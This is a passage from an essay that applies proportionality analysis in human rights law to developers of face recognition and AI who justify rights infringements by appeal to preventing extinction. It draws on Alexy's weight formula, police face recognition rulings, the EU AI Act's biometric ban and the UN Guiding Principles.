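| As above, but survival has weight 1,000 | 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1,000 × ¼ = 250 | 0.016, survival prevails |

The order fails easily if the weights are equal. Giving survival the highest weight on Alexy's scale produces a stalemate, and giving it a weight of 1,000 makes it prevail even when the evidence is poor and the records hardly help. A weight that high makes every other figure irrelevant, much as counting 10²⁴ future people overwhelms any moral threshold. Alexy allows finer scales, but *Human Dignity and Proportionality Analysis* (2015) also gives human dignity an unusually high abstract weight. If the order infringed the patients' dignity and dignity had a weight of 4, the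 patients would clearly prevail in the second row instead of reaching a stalemate.

The fourth row shows that a small probability counts in I₂, which is what the aim would lose without this particular measure, and not in R₂, which is how good the evidence is. If the records would cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, a judge could reasonably score that loss as light, however terrible extinction would be. A consequentialist would object that the loss isn't light, because it amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, because somebody has to choose the score before multiplying.

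Speculative assumptions can also count heavily under the reliability scale, because an assumption that is merely not evidently false keeps a quarter of its force, and a high abstract weight can make up for the reduction. But Alexy has a second rule, which requires more certain assumptions for more serious interferences. He replies to critics of arithmetic in law that each number only stands for a proposition, such as "the interference is serious", which a lawyer still has to defend with reasons. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* disputes whether his theory represents how the German court applies the test.

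### Police face recognition in the courts

South Wales Police used live face recognition on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The cameras scanned the faces of everyone who passed and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the force's policies left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. One category of the watchlist covered anybody about whom the police wanted intelligence. The force had also failed to check properly whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, and the judges understood this but did not accept it as an excuse for the force's failure to check.

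Those findings settled the case, but the judges considered the balance anyway and found it fair. The first deployment had led to two arrests, and the second had picked out someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The system had discarded Bridges's data almost at once. His lawyers wanted the court to count the intrusion on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges answered that a negligible impact does not carry more weight just because other people suffer it too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." They accepted that a challenge to a general policy might require a court to consider everyone affected.

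This reasoning suggests that tiny losses of privacy don't add up to a large one, so a laboratory that copies 100 million people's posts could use it as a defense. But the laboratory would then have trouble explaining why lowering the risk of death by one in a million for each of 8 billion people should count as saving 8,000 lives.

The interference was much worse in *Glukhin v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester and a banner on the Moscow underground. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him within two days, and arrested him on the underground several days later. The court accepted that they had used face recognition both to identify him and to find him, although Russian law didn't require them to record its use. His offence was failing to give notice of a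 peaceful one-man demonstration. The judges ruled that live face recognition requires "the highest level of justification" and found no pressing social need for face recognition in this case. They awarded him €9,800.

On 21 April 2026, in the latest British judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live face recognition. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom London police had stopped after a false match with his brother, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Unlike the Welsh policy, the London one limits deployments to three kinds of situation, such as crime hotspots, and specifies who may go on a watchlist. The judges decided only that these rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants had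 not argued that the policy was disproportionate.

The ruling, which the police called a victory, leaves most of the test unapplied. Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court did not consider whether the scanning was necessary and declined to speculate about permanent cameras. In June the force announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that during a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. A court applying all four stages would want to know how many of those arrests police could have made by ordinary means. In *Facial recognition fight*, Big Brother Watch asks for donations to fund Thompson's planned appeal.

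### The European Union's ban

The EU has settled some questions of proportionality by legislation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions.

- Police may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
- They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
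- They may use it to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country must pass its own law before its police can rely on these exceptions. Officers then need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if the request is refused.

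In the exception for threats to life, European legislators let a danger outweigh the privacy of a crowd only if it is specific and imminent. A general fear that AI may one day escape control doesn't meet that standard. The ban doesn't cover the hypothetical firm's software, though, because that software searches stored photographs after a crime. Article 5 also forbids building a face database by untargeted scraping of the internet, as Clearview has done, and that prohibition has no exception for saving lives.

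### Rights that courts refuse to balance

In 2002 Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped and killed an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt. Police arrested him after he collected the ransom. A senior officer believed the boy might still be alive and ordered a subordinate to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain. Within about ten minutes, Gäfgen revealed where the body was. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment, which Article 3 of the Convention prohibits absolutely. The prohibition applied even though the officers were trying to save a child and Gäfgen was guilty. The court left his murder conviction in place because he had confessed again at his trial.

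The protection against wrongful arrest is weaker than the ban on torture but stronger than the right to privacy. Article 5 of the Convention, on liberty, has no general exception for measures that are necessary in a democratic society. It lists the only permitted grounds for detention, which include reasonable suspicion of a crime but not raising money for a good cause. A state may lawfully arrest someone who turns out to be innocent if it had good grounds. Without such grounds, it can't defend the arrest by pointing to lives saved elsewhere.

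In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if this was the only way to stop the hijackers from killing people with it. Parliament had passed the law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as mere objects and violates their dignity and right to life, even if they have only minutes to live.

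That description is odd by the usual test for double effect, since shooting down the aircraft would work just as well if only the hijackers were on board. Alexy points to another part of the judgment, where the court doubted that officials could reliably know, in the few minutes available, that the passengers would die anyway. On his reading, the objection in such cases rests largely on weak evidence. The difference matters for a developer because better evidence could overcome Alexy's objection but not the court's.

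The judges left open whether people might have to give up their lives if that were the only way to save the constitutional order from destruction. An advocate for AI safety could argue that extinction is a case of this kind. But the court was discussing what citizens might owe their state, and nothing in the judgment suggests that they could owe the same to a company.

### Does balancing dissolve rights?

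In "Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?" (2009), Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that balancing assumes a common scale for rights and public interests, and that no such scale exists. A right then becomes one more interest, which yields whenever the opposing interests are large enough. He also objected that balancing counts interests that should be excluded, such as a majority's wish not to hear opinions that offend it. Jürgen Habermas made the related complaint that balancing is irrational and deprives rights of their normative power, which Alexy tries to answer in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*.

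Alexy replies that judges can't avoid comparing. Nobody can defend a serious interference as correct if it brings only a trivial benefit, and recognizing this already involves balancing. The formula structures moral arguments rather than replacing them. His scale also rises from 1 to 2 to 4, so the case needed to override a right grows quickly as the interference gets worse, but Tsakyrakis could answer that a large enough number still overrides the right.

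Kumm and Walen (2013), in *Human Dignity and Proportionality*, try to keep the proportionality test without losing the constraints. They think balancing can take different forms in different kinds of case. Judges applying proportionality could therefore demand far more justification for using a person as a means than for harming someone as a side effect. This version comes close to threshold deontology and shares the problem of where to set the threshold. A critic could also say that judges make the important moral judgment before they start balancing, when they decide what sort of treatment they are looking at. That seems right, but it is a weak objection if the judges say so openly.

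In *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* (2021), Spector goes further and rejects balancing. He argues that proportionality, like utilitarian balancing, leaves judges to follow their intuitions, and that courts should instead commit themselves to rules about which rights come first. Such rules would make rulings easier to predict, but strict rankings are hard to apply to actions that only might infringe the higher right.

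### Companies and the UN Guiding Principles

Proportionality is mainly a test for governments. The man the firm helped to jail could bring a human rights claim against the police, but he would usually have to sue the firm under ordinary law. Governments do have duties to protect people from companies, so he might also complain that the state had failed to regulate its suppliers. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose extending human rights duties to AI developers and to the systems themselves. An advanced system would discard a plan if it predicted that an adjudicator would find that the plan violated someone's right against interference. Their main aim is to prevent future disasters, which suggests that people who worry about catastrophe need not see rights as an obstacle.

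The main international standard for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles aren't legally binding, though companies including Microsoft and Google have committed to following them. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms, and should try to prevent harms directly linked to its products through its business relationships. The face recognition firm's responsibility therefore continues after the sale. If the firm can't deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe.

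The principles also address the firm's defence almost directly. Companies may support human rights in other ways, such as through charity, but under the official commentary "this does not offset a failure to respect human rights throughout their operations." Research to prevent extinction is surely support of this kind when the firm adds nothing to the danger. The firm would still have failed in its responsibility to the ten, however many lives the research might save.

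This rule applies less clearly to a laboratory that makes its own dangerous model safer, since doing so is part of respecting people's rights rather than a separate good deed. It also doesn't help a laboratory that must choose which of two harms to cause, as with the biased chatbot filter.

### What a developer would have to show

If a legislature required developers to pass the full proportionality test, preventing human extinction would count as a legitimate aim, but a developer would need evidence that it infringed the right for that purpose. A face recognition firm would struggle to show this if its board papers covered only market share.

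Suitability is normally an easy stage to pass, because most measures help their aim a little. A measure that works against its aim is unsuitable, so the stage would be unusually hard for an AI laboratory, which would have to show that it wasn't increasing the danger by speeding up a race.

The result of the least intrusive means test depends on how it is worded. In Alexy's version, the alternative has to serve the aim equally well. The firm could then say that it needn't hire trained examiners, because they would cost 1% of its safety budget and so wouldn't serve the aim equally well. The British version asks whether the alternative would *unacceptably* compromise the aim. The firm would fail this test, since losing 1% of a safety gain to keep eight innocent people out of jail would not be unacceptable. The British wording is the better one to apply to developers, because almost any precaution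 uses resources they could have spent on research, and Alexy's wording would let them reject it for that reason.

If the firm hired the examiners, a judge would still have to weigh the two remaining arrests at the balancing stage. Jailing an innocent person is a serious and certain harm, so it scores 4 if liberty has an abstract weight of 1. If the judge gives human survival a weight of 4 but rates a one-in-a-million difference as light, the firm's side scores 1 with poor evidence, which loses, and 4 with perfect evidence, which only ties.

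The laboratory that copies old forum posts would have a stronger case. If the loss of privacy is light, the same poor evidence produces a stalemate, although copying posts about someone's health would probably count as at least a moderate interference and tip the result against the laboratory. But in Alexy's scheme, a stalemate leaves the choice to the legislature, which answers to voters. A laboratory doesn't answer to voters, so it would still need a law allowing it to copy the posts.
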